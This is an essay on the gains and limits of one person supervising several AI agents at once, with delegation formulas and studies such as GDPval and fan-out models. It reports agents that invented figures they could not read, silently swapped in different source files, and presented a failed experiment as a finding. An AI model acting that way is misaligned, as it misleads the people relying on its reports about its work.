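# Running Many AI Agents at Once: Gains from Parallel Work and the Limits of Human Supervision

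## What it means to run several AI agents at once

An AI agent is a system that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools, for example to edit files or run tests, without a person directing each step. One person can run several agents on different tasks at the same time, a practice that has spread mainly among software developers. Even if each agent is slower or less dependable than its user, the user may finish more in total by doing other work while the agents run. But the user still has to explain the tasks, answer questions and check the results, and the time this takes limits how many agents one person can put to good use.

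Suppose a developer starts at nine o'clock with three tickets, which are written requests for small pieces of work. One is to correct the date on an invoice page, another is to write tests for a payment module, and the third is to upgrade a library. She spends twelve minutes writing a brief for each, gives each brief to a separate agent, and returns to her own design document. At 9:20 the invoice agent sends a question about whether to change invoices already sent out, and she needs three minutes to find the answer. At 9:35 the tests are ready, and she takes ten minutes to read and accept them. At 9:50 she notices that the library agent is stuck retrying the same failed installation. She reads the log and gives the agent a different instruction, and five minutes later it is working again.

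By ten o'clock one ticket is finished, two are under way, and she has had half an hour for the design document. The other half hour was handling time, the time a person spends on a delegated task for briefing, answering questions, checking and repair. The finished ticket took fourteen minutes of it, four to write the brief and ten to read the result. She saved twenty-six minutes if writing the tests herself would have taken forty, but lost four if it would have taken ten.

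Each of her three running conversations is a session, normally devoted to one task. Concurrency is the number of agents working for her at the same moment. It is three at 9:15 and two while the invoice agent waits for its answer. An agent can also start its own agents, called subagents, which the developer never deals with directly. The invoice agent might start one to find every place in the code that formats a date. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer whose weblog has followed parallel agents since 2025, gives the usual reason for using subagents. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text in working memory, generally about a million tokens (word fragments) at most, and it often does better below 200,000. A subagent searches in a separate memory, which leaves more of the main session's memory free.

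### Many tasks, or many agents on one task

A count of agents is hard to interpret without knowing what they are working on. In November 2025 Willison had agents running in six terminal windows, each applying the same upgrade instructions to a different code repository, and ended up with six separate sets of changes. When many agents work on many tasks like this, each extra agent can add a finished piece of work but also adds something to check.

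Several agents can also attempt the same task. *Your AI coding agents need a manager* (Osmani, 2026) describes a control panel, previewed by the code-hosting company GitHub, that can run different companies' agents on one task so that the user can compare the results. If each attempt has a 50% chance of being usable and attempts fail independently, three attempts at one task give an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of at least one usable result, while three agents on three different tasks produce 1.5 usable results on average. Repeating a task therefore makes a usable result more likely, but fewer tasks get done. The improvement is probably smaller than the formula suggests, because agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Someone also has to work out which of the three attempts is the good one.

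Agents can also divide one large project among themselves. In January 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, set hundreds of agents to work building a web browser from scratch. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judging agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. The agents ran for close to a week and wrote over a million lines of code. Willison compiled the result and got a working browser with obvious rendering glitches. The Chinese model Kimi K2.5 can split a job among up to 100 subagents, which its developer says cuts the running time by a factor of up to 4.5. The hard part is dividing the work and combining the results. The person in charge may have only one session open and one product to judge, so the number of agents doesn't show how many separate tasks a person can supervise.

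### How parallel sessions became a habit

Early coding assistants completed a line or answered a question, then waited for the next instruction. Running a second one would have helped little, because each needed a person's input every few moments. Running several at once became useful when agents could work unattended for minutes, and later for hours.

During 2025 engineers began to report running several agents at once. Gergely Orosz, in *New trend*, an article in a newsletter for software engineers, recounts an interview with Sid Bidasaria of the AI company Anthropic, who mentioned at the end that a few agents had been running throughout. The same article quotes Willison, who had doubted the idea because people must review code that AI writes, and a single model already produced it faster than he could comfortably read. He changed his mind after noticing that some jobs, such as research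 and routine maintenance, could run alongside his main work without much extra mental load, though he still reviewed and merged only one significant change at a time.

Orosz had heard of success with parallel agents only from senior engineers. One explanation, from a remark of his that Willison (2025) posted that October, is that such people already spend their days overseeing other people's work and making progress in short, interrupted stretches. But Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, told Orosz that he now started parallel agents less often because his mind could review only so much.

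Developers still began running more agents at once. Peter Steinberger, a developer and heavy user, described running three to eight side by side in October 2025. In a widely shared thread in January 2026, Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, said he kept five sessions open in a terminal and another five to ten in the browser, and started some from his phone to look at later. Osmani considers this extreme and thinks a handful of background agents suits most people. He divides his own work by how much attention it needs. Four or five agents handle bounded jobs in the background, while he follows three to five other sessions closely because they involve architecture or product decisions. A total of ten sessions can therefore include two very different kinds of supervision. All these accounts come from enthusiasts, some of whom build the tools, so they are better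 evidence of what a practiced user can do than of what is typical.

### Slower, less reliable, or to a lower standard

The case for running agents in parallel is most interesting when the agents are worse at a task than the person who would otherwise do it. They may work more slowly, less reliably, or to a lower standard. These shortcomings do not always occur together, and they place different demands on the supervisor.

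Slowness matters least, because a person can do other work while an agent runs and doesn't need to watch it. Agents that write code are mostly no longer slow, as Willison's trouble keeping up with one model suggests. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can still take a long time. In simulations by OpenAI, its model GPT-6 Astra took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and scored 72.6%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%.

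Reliability is harder to get around, since a failed task comes back to the person. The best-known measure of it is the time horizon, which the evaluation group METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran models on the same tasks, and estimated the task length, in human time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. The figure describes how hard the work is for people, and the agent may run for far less time.

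By this measure progress has been very fast. The leading models stood at about an hour in March 2025. A year later, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. By November 2026 recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on METR's latest update. The update itself, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, compared with the roughly seven months METR (2026) had found for 2019 to 2025.

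A 50% horizon is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so the usable length is much shorter for work that has to be right. The estimates are also imprecise for the longest horizons. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, and Faisal notes that most human times in METR's new set are estimates.

The larger doubt is whether success on checkable tasks carries over to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal AI use to calculate the length of task that models complete 80% of the time. As Faisal reports the result, it was about sixteen minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart, at the same success rate, were 33 and 41 times as long. Naam had to infer those estimates from the models' scores on a general capability index, and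 critics have questioned that step. But even if the inference overstates the gap fivefold, the tasks that models complete at that rate would still be much shorter in real work than in tests.

An agent can also finish a task but do it worse than the person would have. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's daily work. Graders scored the output by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and no model met it on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for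 anyone hoping to use models to check the work.

A score of 65% can leave the person with more than 35% of the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round in which GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and set the limit on the length of the tested models' answers so low that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the failures as a key finding about the models. Such an error is easy to fix once somebody notices it, but noticing it takes a reader who understands the experiment and does more than glance at a tidy report. The time spent on that reading is part of handling time.

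For some purposes, work only has to meet a lower standard. *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks* (Bove, 2026) reports on a study in which people with experience of each job scored AI output on more than 11,000 mostly text-based tasks. Models from late 2025 produced work that was usable without edits on roughly 65% of the tasks. Epoch's 65%, by contrast, is a share of the points on a grading sheet. The chance that graders rated the work superior never rose above 50% at any task length.

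On some tasks, models now do at least as well as people. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimization tasks. In Epoch's November round, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analyzing a data center. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch had by then dropped a basic chart-making task from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try.

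Agents still fall short on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, and the staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even there, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. The premise that the agent is weaker therefore holds for only a shrinking part of present-day work.

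### Three positions

Some think running weaker agents in parallel is worthwhile, because work an agent does while its user is busy elsewhere is a gain even if the user could have done it better. Others think human attention sets the limit, because the user must brief the agent, answer its questions and check its work in each session, and a few sessions are enough to fill the day. Still others accept this limit but think it can rise a long way as automatic tests, reviewing agents and orchestrators (agents that hand tasks to other agents and report to the person) take over much of the supervision.

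Much of the disagreement is about quantities. One is handling time, compared with the time the person would have needed to do the task alone. Another is the acceptance rate, the share of delegated tasks whose result the person can use without redoing the work. A rejected attempt may still be useful. Geoffrey Litt, a programmer whom Willison quotes, has agents try big changes over lunch or overnight. He often discards the result but uses it as a sketch of where to go. A rejected attempt may also leave problems that someone has to fix. Other questions are whether people check the fifth session as carefully as the first, and whether agents can take over the checking without missing errors that a person would have caught. Even if all of this works, the extra output has value only if somebody wants it.

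## The case that weaker agents pay off when run in parallel

Suppose a person can do a job in four hours, while an agent needs five and gets it right only half the time. Although the person is the better worker, she can still gain by using the agent if she has other work to do while it runs. She then spends only the handling time on the job, which can be well under four hours. Economists call this reasoning comparative advantage when it concerns people. A lawyer who types faster than her assistant still gains by leaving the typing to him, because it frees her to do legal work.

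### Human time per finished task

Ten such jobs would take her forty hours alone. If she hands all ten to agents and spends half an hour briefing and checking each one, she uses five hours. Five of the attempts fail, and she finishes those jobs herself. If a failed attempt still saves her a quarter of the work, each of the five takes three hours instead of four, or fifteen in all. The ten jobs then take her twenty hours, so she can finish twice as many in the same time.

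To put this generally, let H be the person's own time for a task and s the time she spends on briefing, answering questions and checking. Let p be the acceptance rate and v the salvage share, the fraction of her own working time that an unfinished or rejected attempt still saves. She spends s on every task. With probability 1 − p the attempt fails and leaves her (1 − v)H of work. On average, a finished task costs her

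s + (1 − p)(1 − v)H

hours. The agent's running time, A, doesn't appear. It comes back if she sits and waits, because she then pays A as well, and in the example each job takes 5 + 2 = 7 hours. The same agent therefore cuts her output by more than 40% or doubles it, depending only on what she does while it runs.

Most people would fall somewhere in between. With one agent at a time, she breaks even if she uses three of the five hours of waiting productively. Running several at once makes breaking even easier because the tasks share the same wait. If all ten agents ran together and she did nothing while waiting, the idle time would add only half an hour per job, for a total of 2.5 hours. So parallel sessions can be worthwhile even for someone with no other work to do.

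The formula assumes that all her hours are interchangeable and that the extra tasks are worth doing. It leaves out the effort of switching between jobs, the time finished work waits for her review, and the price of running the agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) puts the median agent use of OpenAI's researchers in October at $2,400 a day at list prices. Someone who spent that much while finishing four tasks a day, as in the example, would pay $600 per task to save two hours, which makes sense only if an hour of her time is worth at least $300.

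Human time is also harder to measure than running time. Timing the job in the example from brief to completion would give about seven hours, whether the person spent five of them idle or doing something else. In February 2026, METR (2026) judged its own measurements of time per task unreliable for developers who use several agents at once. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) addresses this by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting each window once, no matter how many sessions the person typed in. By that measure, people who ran more agents at once tended to save more time, though the analysis cannot show that the extra agents caused the difference.

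### How much checking the gain can bear

The doubling depends on the numbers chosen for the example, and modest changes can erase it.

| Assumption | Human hours per finished task | Tasks finished in an eight-hour day |
|---|---|---|
| The person works alone | 4 | 2 |
| She delegates and waits idle | 7 | 1.1 |
| She delegates and does other work (s = 0.5, p = 0.5, v = 0.25) | 2 | 4 |
| As above, but failed attempts add a quarter to the work (v = −0.25) | 3 | 2.7 |
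| Briefing and checking take two hours, and failed attempts save nothing (s = 2, v = 0) | 4 | 2 |
| She retries each failure until it succeeds, and failures are independent | 1 | 8 |

Delegating saves time whenever the human time per finished task is less than H. Rearranging that condition gives

s < H[p + v(1 − p)].

The expression in square brackets is the average share of the job that an attempt saves her, counting the whole job if it succeeds and the fraction v if it fails. In the main example this is 62.5%, so she would do better alone only if briefing and checking took more than two and a half hours. If failed attempts save nothing, the limit is two hours, which is why the fifth row of the table shows no gain. If they add a quarter to the work, the limit is an hour and a half.

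The condition also gives the lowest success rate at which an agent is still worth using. If briefing and checking take half an hour on a four-hour job, an agent whose failed attempts save no work has to succeed only one time in eight. If failed attempts add a quarter to the work, it has to succeed 30% of the time. If they save a quarter of the work, the agent is worth using even if it never succeeds, because each attempt takes half an hour of briefing and checking and saves an hour.

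Recent success rates at OpenAI are well above the lower of these thresholds. According to The Rundown AI, the company's agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight, without human intervention. For a six-hour task, a 35% success rate allows up to 2.1 hours of briefing and checking, even if every failed attempt is worthless. But OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the preceding six months involved at least one human intervention. Time spent intervening counts toward s, and the person has to be available to intervene, so they may not be entirely free for other work during the agent's five hours.

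Success rates also vary widely between kinds of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). If failed attempts save no time, delegating the checks saves time on average as long as briefing the agent and reviewing its work take less than 79% of the time a person would need to do the job. For the coding tasks, the limit is 25%. Someone who knows which jobs suit an agent can therefore save more time than the overall success rate suggests. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, and some of the improvement since then may have come from choosing more suitable tasks, since The Rundown AI notes that the mix of delegated tasks changed over the period.

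Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Suppose a person delegates a one-hour task that the agent gets right 90% of the time and a seven-hour task that it gets right 10% of the time. The average length is four hours and the average acceptance rate is 50%, so with half an hour of handling per task and no salvage, the formula gives 2.5 hours per task. But when each task is calculated separately, the short one takes her 0.6 hours and the long one 6.8, an average of 3.7. She saves only 0.3 hours per task, rather than the 1.5 predicted from the averages, because the failures fall mostly on the long task. Agents generally do fail more often on longer tasks, so using averages in the formula will tend to overestimate what delegation saves.

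### When a failed attempt still helps

A rejected attempt can save time because doing a task involves more than producing the final result. An agent that fails to fix a bug may still have found the file that contains it, reproduced it reliably, or written a test that the eventual fix has to pass. An agent that gets stuck on a redesign may have shown that the design won't work, which could have taken the person a day to find out. The benefit is the time she saves. An attempt that looks 80% complete may save her far less than 80% of her time, because the missing part is often the difficult one and she has to understand the rest before she can build on it.

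She still has to redo the work from scratch when the agent solved a different problem from the one she meant, or when its output mixes correct and invented material and she can't tell which is which. If ten of the 200 figures in a spreadsheet are made up, and finding them means going back to all 200 original documents, the salvage share is zero even though 95% of the figures are right.

The salvage share can be negative only if an attempt does damage that deleting the result doesn't undo, because otherwise the person could discard the attempt and lose nothing. The agent may have changed a database or sent messages to a customer. It may also have misled her about the cause of a bug, so that she spends an hour looking in the wrong place. Giving each agent its own copy of the files protects against the first kind of damage, but it can't stop her from believing a plausible wrong explanation.

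### Trying again instead of taking over

Instead of finishing every failed task herself, as assumed so far, the person could send it back to an agent. If each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, she needs 1/p attempts on average and spends an average of s/p of her time on each finished task. In the example that is one hour, half of what she spends if she takes over after the first failure, and it no longer depends on the length of the task. In *How many agents can you manage*, the investor Tunguz describes very productive software engineers who work in much this way. They specify ten to fifteen tasks in detail, send them to agents and review the results, then throw away half of the work and restart it with an improved prompt. This is an anecdote, but its acceptance rate happens to match the example's.

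This result depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. A 50% acceptance rate could mean that the agent has a 50% chance on every task, or that it always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the other half. In the second case, retrying never helps. Sending each failure back once before taking over would then raise the human time per task from 2 hours to 2.25, whereas with independent failures it would lower it to 1.5. Real tasks are presumably a mixture. An agent that failed because a download timed out may well succeed on the next run, while one that lacks some fact about the company's accounts will keep failing until somebody supplies it.

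Retrying can still be worthwhile when the odds of success have fallen a good deal. In the example, taking over after one failure would take the person three hours. Another attempt would take half an hour of her time, so it is worthwhile if its chance of success is above one in six. A better brief may raise that chance. Two or three similar failures in a row are a good reason to think it has fallen below one in six, and she has to spend time checking each new attempt, however little the agent charges.

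### GDPval's version of the calculation

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI researchers, applied a similar formula to real office work. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of fourteen years of experience, wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other experts then compared the models' work with a professional's without knowing which was which. On the 220 public tasks, professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do the work, while reviewing a model's attempt took 109 minutes.

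The paper then asks how long a task would take if an expert tried the model once, reviewed the result, and did the job herself if it wasn't good enough. Its answer is

M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's running time, R the review time and w the model's win rate, meaning how often graders preferred its work to the professional's. This is the human-time formula with a salvage share of zero, review but no briefing, and the running time added back in. The paper also considers repeated tries, in which the expert keeps asking for new attempts. As the number of tries grows, the expected time approaches (M + R)/w, the equivalent of s/p with a wait included.

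| Model | Win rate | Speed gain, one try | Speed gain, repeated tries | Cost gain, one try | Cost gain, repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

A figure below 1 means that the expert would have done better alone. GPT-5 produced its work 90 times as fast as the professionals and for less than 1/400 of the cost, but once an expert had reviewed it and redone the failures, the gain in speed shrank to 12%. With GPT-4o the expert lost time, and lost more with each further try, which took 109 minutes to review and succeeded one time in eight. Reviewing took 27% as long as doing the work, so if failed work can't be salvaged, a model has to win at least 27% of the time to break even. The results roughly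 match this threshold, since o4-mini won 29% of the time and barely saved any time.

All four models are long out of date, so the ratios are now mainly a record of how the calculation came out in 2025. They are also weak evidence about running agents in parallel, because GPT-5 needed only about four and a half minutes per task, which left little waiting time to fill with other work. The argument for parallel agents applies the same calculation to agents that run for hours.

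The estimate makes the models look less useful than they were, mainly because it counted a try as a success only if it beat a professional's work. When the researchers had further experts rate a sample of GPT-5's losing entries, about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". Another 23% rated the model's version better than the human one, and the rest, nearly half, rated it acceptable but weaker. If the user accepted anything usable, GPT-5's acceptance rate would have been roughly 80%, and the gain from a single try would have been more than twofold. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the user's standard can matter more than the choice between models. Patwardhan and colleagues also point out that they penalize repeated tries too heavily, because a professional would correct the prompt after a failure and get faster at reviewing the same task.

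Other features of the estimate also favor the models. It leaves out the time experts spent writing the prompts, which were detailed and came with all the necessary files. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length, omitting details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse. The estimate also multiplies an average failure rate by an average task length, even though win rates were highest on tasks under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. If the tasks GPT-5 lost made up 72% of the working hours instead of 61%, its gain from a single try would disappear.

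Models have improved a lot since then, and a higher acceptance rate removes most of the redoing, but people still have to review the work. Even with a perfect model, a person who still spent 109 minutes checking a 404-minute task could do at most 3.7 times as much as before.

### Faster, cheaper and less often right

Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford made a more direct comparison in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work* (2025). They set sixteen tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. They hired 48 qualified freelancers, three for each task, and gave the same tasks to four agent set-ups: ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands with two different models. They recorded what the freelancers and agents did on screen, and used programs to check the results at several stages of each task.

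The agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed correctly, agents took 88.3% less time, so a person could have tried each agent without waiting long. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model, which is 96.2% or 90.4% less. The low price matters more than the speed to the case for running agents in parallel, because a failed attempt wastes little money, though it wastes little human time only if the person can quickly recognize that it failed.

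That was often hard. In one task, which people found trivial, the agent had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another agent had trouble extracting numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for the reports and worked from different files. Such behavior affects every human term in the formula. It lowers the acceptance rate, leaves little to salvage, and makes even correct results slower to check, because the person has to compare them with the originals.

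Some of the freelancers chose to use AI tools. Those who used them for single steps worked 24.3% faster than people without AI, while those who handed over whole tasks worked 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging. The parallel argument recommends delegating whole tasks, and the slowdown is only weak evidence against that because it comes from about three recordings. About a quarter of the 48 recordings involved AI tools, and a quarter of those involved handing over the whole task. Wang and colleagues add that people who relied on AI for everything tended to know less about the task, which would have slowed them anyway. These freelancers also did one task at a time, so they couldn't make up for the delay with other work.

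The study includes one demonstration of a better division of labor. Manus had failed a data analysis task because it couldn't find the right files. When a person collected the files first, Manus did the analysis correctly, and the job took 68.7% less time than the person needed alone. The person's step served as a more thorough brief, and the agent could then work unattended. Tasks that need a person partway through are less suited to running several agents, because each such step interrupts the person supervising them.

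### Which tasks qualify

joshnroy, a developer who builds accounting software, describes how this works in practice. Working with one agent at a time, he puts his gain at no more than about 50%, since he still has to plan each change and understand the code before he accepts it. His proposed way past this is to work in batches. He would plan several tasks, let agents carry them all out at once, then review and merge the results. In terms of the formula, a 50% gain means that human time per task is two-thirds of H. Batching can get rid of any waiting included in that, but the plans and reviews take as long as ever. How much it helps him therefore depends on how much of his day was waiting in the first place. He himself expects the outcome to turn on how detailed the plans have to be, how easily he can switch between tasks, and how many of the tasks are independent.

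Delegating a task to weaker agents pays off only if checking the work is much quicker than doing it, and how much quicker varies with the task. A person can check the date on an invoice just by opening it, but to check a legal memo she may have to read every case it cites, which is most of the work of writing it. A task's difficulty is a poor guide to whether it is worth delegating, because the answer to a hard problem can be easy to check and the answer to an easy one can be tedious to verify.

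The mistakes that get past the reviewer also have to be easy to correct. Neither the human-time formula nor GDPval's accounts for errors discovered months later. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing entries as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, which comes to just under 2% of all its attempts. Trying GPT-5 once saved about 44 minutes per task. If every catastrophic error had slipped through, and each had taken more than about forty hours to put right, they would have wiped out that gain. A careful reviewer would have caught many of them, and people make serious mistakes too. But because such errors can outweigh the time saved, the argument is stronger for a code change, which a developer can reverse in a minute, than for a payment or a diagnosis.

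Finally, there have to be enough tasks that don't depend on each other. Software has unusually many. Dettmers (2026), in *Use agents or be left behind*, lists bugs, new features, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and reviews as separate problems that people can work on in parallel, and argues that most other work is very different. If only half of a person's work consists of such tasks, halving the human time on them cuts her total working time by a quarter, so she finishes a third more in the same time rather than twice as much.

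### Separate tasks and divided tasks

Someone with too few separate tasks might split a single large one among several agents. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google and MIT, tested this by comparing single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using models up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some teams an orchestrator handed out the work, in others the agents talked to each other, and in the simplest kind they worked alone and a program joined their answers. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent, so it couldn't do better just by using more computing power.

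The results depended heavily on the kind of task. In financial analysis, a single agent scored 34.9% and a team with an orchestrator scored 63.1%, a relative improvement of 80.8%. The single agent searched news, company filings and other sources one after another, in little depth, while team members could search different sources at the same time. In a planning test based on Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than the single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put six blocks in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the crafting was necessary, and the messages among the agents left them less of the budget for thinking than the single agent had.

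Results for software were closer to those for planning than to those for finance. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports and feature requests, teams scored 2% to 15% lower than single agents. This doesn't contradict Dettmers, because fifty agents can each take one bug report from a backlog of fifty, even if a single report usually can't be divided. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent wherever the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Fewer tasks should therefore be worth dividing as models improve. However, the experiment included only twenty software tasks for each set-up, and its models are now more than a year old.

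The case for giving separate tasks to separate agents still holds. An agent writing tests for a payment module doesn't need to know about another agent's work on an invoice page, so nothing gets lost in messages between them. Problems arise when tasks only look separate. If two agents change the same payment code in incompatible ways, each result may pass inspection by itself but fail when the person combines them, and the time she spends reconciling them counts as handling time for both. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), which takes its title from Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, studied agents that share a project. Efficiency did not rise in proportion to the number of agents, because unstructured communication among them created growing overhead. More structured coordination kept that overhead down.

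## The case that human attention sets the limit

Those who think human attention sets the limit accept that an agent can save time on a single task. They doubt that a tenth agent adds much, because its work has to wait for the same person who reviews the work of the other nine.

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, bases the argument on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If part of a job has to happen one step at a time, extra processors speed up only the rest, so a job that is half sequential can never go more than twice as fast. Osmani, a software engineer, sees human judgment as the sequential part. He concludes that people should run only as many agents as they can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". In *Your parallel Agent limit* (Osmani, 2026), he puts his own limit at three or four sessions, depending on the work. Two agents on unfamiliar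 design problems use up his attention faster than four on routine migrations, and a precise brief keeps an agent from coming back with questions.

Danjou, a chief executive, describes the same limit outside programming in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. He has five to twenty agents working on marketing, sales, personnel and data, and most finish within a couple of minutes and need a decision from him. On a good day he keeps to about six, and when he runs fifteen he is overwhelmed by noon. He makes an exception for long mechanical jobs, which can run for hours without him. He argues that faster agents wouldn't help with the other work, because they would only need his decisions sooner.

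Superset, which makes software for running coding agents side by side, gives a similar figure in *managing coding agents in parallel*. Its staff can reliably manage five to seven agents each, and most of those agents spend more time waiting for review than working. Superset has a reason to stress the problem because it sells a remedy, but it has little reason to understate how many agents its own staff can handle.

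These are personal reports, and they don't explain why the limit is four or six sessions or what would change it. Researchers in robotics, factory operations and economics studied closely related questions long before coding agents existed.

### Fan-out

In 2003 Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, asked how many robots one person could operate. Their answer depends on two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the person stops attending to it. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it going again. The number of robots one person can keep busy, which they called fan-out, is

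(neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time,

or neglect time divided by interaction time, plus one.

The agent from the last section runs for five hours and needs an average of two hours of handling per task, so the formula gives 7/2, or 3.5 agents. While one agent runs, the person has time to handle two and a half others, and the formula's "plus one" counts the agent that is running. Each agent takes up two-sevenths of her time.

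The plus one is easy to misapply. In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood point out that a car keeps moving while the driver steers, whereas a factory robot stands still while someone sets it up. Their version of the formula counts only active machines. If an agent stops while its user reads its work, she can keep 3.5 sessions going, with 2.5 agents running at any moment. Danjou's version leaves out the plus one, so it gives the lower figure.

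Olsen and Wood tested the idea by having groups of eight people race to find ten targets in computer-generated mazes. Each person had 18 simulated robots, far more than anyone could direct, and fan-out was measured as the average number in motion. People kept only 1.5 of the simplest robots moving, because these stopped at the first obstacle. The figure was 2.9 for robots that bounced off obstacles and 5.1 for robots that planned a way around them. All three kinds had the same controls, so the formula should have given the same interaction time for each, and it nearly did. The test is indirect because most interaction time is spent thinking, which nobody could time.

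Neglect time depends on the user as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood measured how long their robots could run unattended, but the times were too high to fit the formula because people stepped in early. They did so when they saw a dead end coming or didn't trust the robot to get past a small problem. By the same reasoning, a developer who checks on an agent every twenty minutes has a neglect time of twenty minutes, even if the agent could have run all afternoon.

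Fan-out also counts busy machines rather than finished work. Olsen and Goodrich note that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time by slowing it down. If the agent in the example took ten hours instead of five, fan-out would rise from 3.5 to 6, but the person would still need two hours for each task and would finish no more of them. The number of open sessions is an even weaker measure of finished work. If Danjou's agents run for two minutes each, he can keep six of them busy only by dealing with each in 24 seconds. If he takes longer, some are always waiting for him.

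Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added that waiting to the formula. The original assumes that the operator turns to each vehicle the moment it needs her. In practice she may be busy with another one, or she may not have noticed the problem. They therefore add the average wait to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait) + 1.

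If each agent in the example waited an hour, the result would drop from 3.5 to 2.7.

In their experiment, twelve people each supervised four simulated drones. Drones waited an average of 35 seconds when they queued behind another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed a problem. Including these waits lowered the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on which software the operator used. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough. People whose software suggested changes to the schedule struggled most, because they kept adjusting the schedule and missed other problems.

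Agents can run into trouble unnoticed, much as drones can. The developer in the opening example had an agent that kept retrying a failed installation until she happened to read its log. She can get a notification when an agent finishes, but an agent that hasn't detected its own mistake won't send one about it. Queuing matters less for coding agents than for drones, because a waiting drone may fly into danger, whereas a waiting agent usually loses only its own time, which matters little. A queue of idle agents is therefore a weak reason to run fewer of them, unless the queue also slows the person down.

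### One repairer and several machines

Factories have long had a version of this problem. One mechanic looks after several machines that stop at unpredictable times, and when two stop together, one stands idle until the mechanic is free. Engineers call this machine interference, and there was enough research on it for a review in 1985. *A survey of the machine interference problem* (Haque and Armstrong, 2007) covers the work published since then. Here the machines are agents, a stoppage is an agent that has finished or got stuck, and the repair is a person's handling of that agent.

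Suppose the person has three sessions open. Each agent runs for an average of five hours and then needs an average of two hours of her time. She handles one agent at a time and gives it a new task as soon as she finishes with the old one. Assume that all times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short, a few are very long, and how long an agent has been running doesn't help predict when it will stop. It is then enough to track k, the number of agents running, which can be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

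That number goes down when an agent stops. Each does so once every five hours on average, so with k running it happens k/5 times an hour. The number goes up when she finishes handling a task, which happens once every two hours while there is anything to handle. Over a long period, steps up from k − 1 to k must be as frequent as steps back down. If p(k) is the share of time with k agents running, then

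p(k − 1) × 1/2 = p(k) × k/5,

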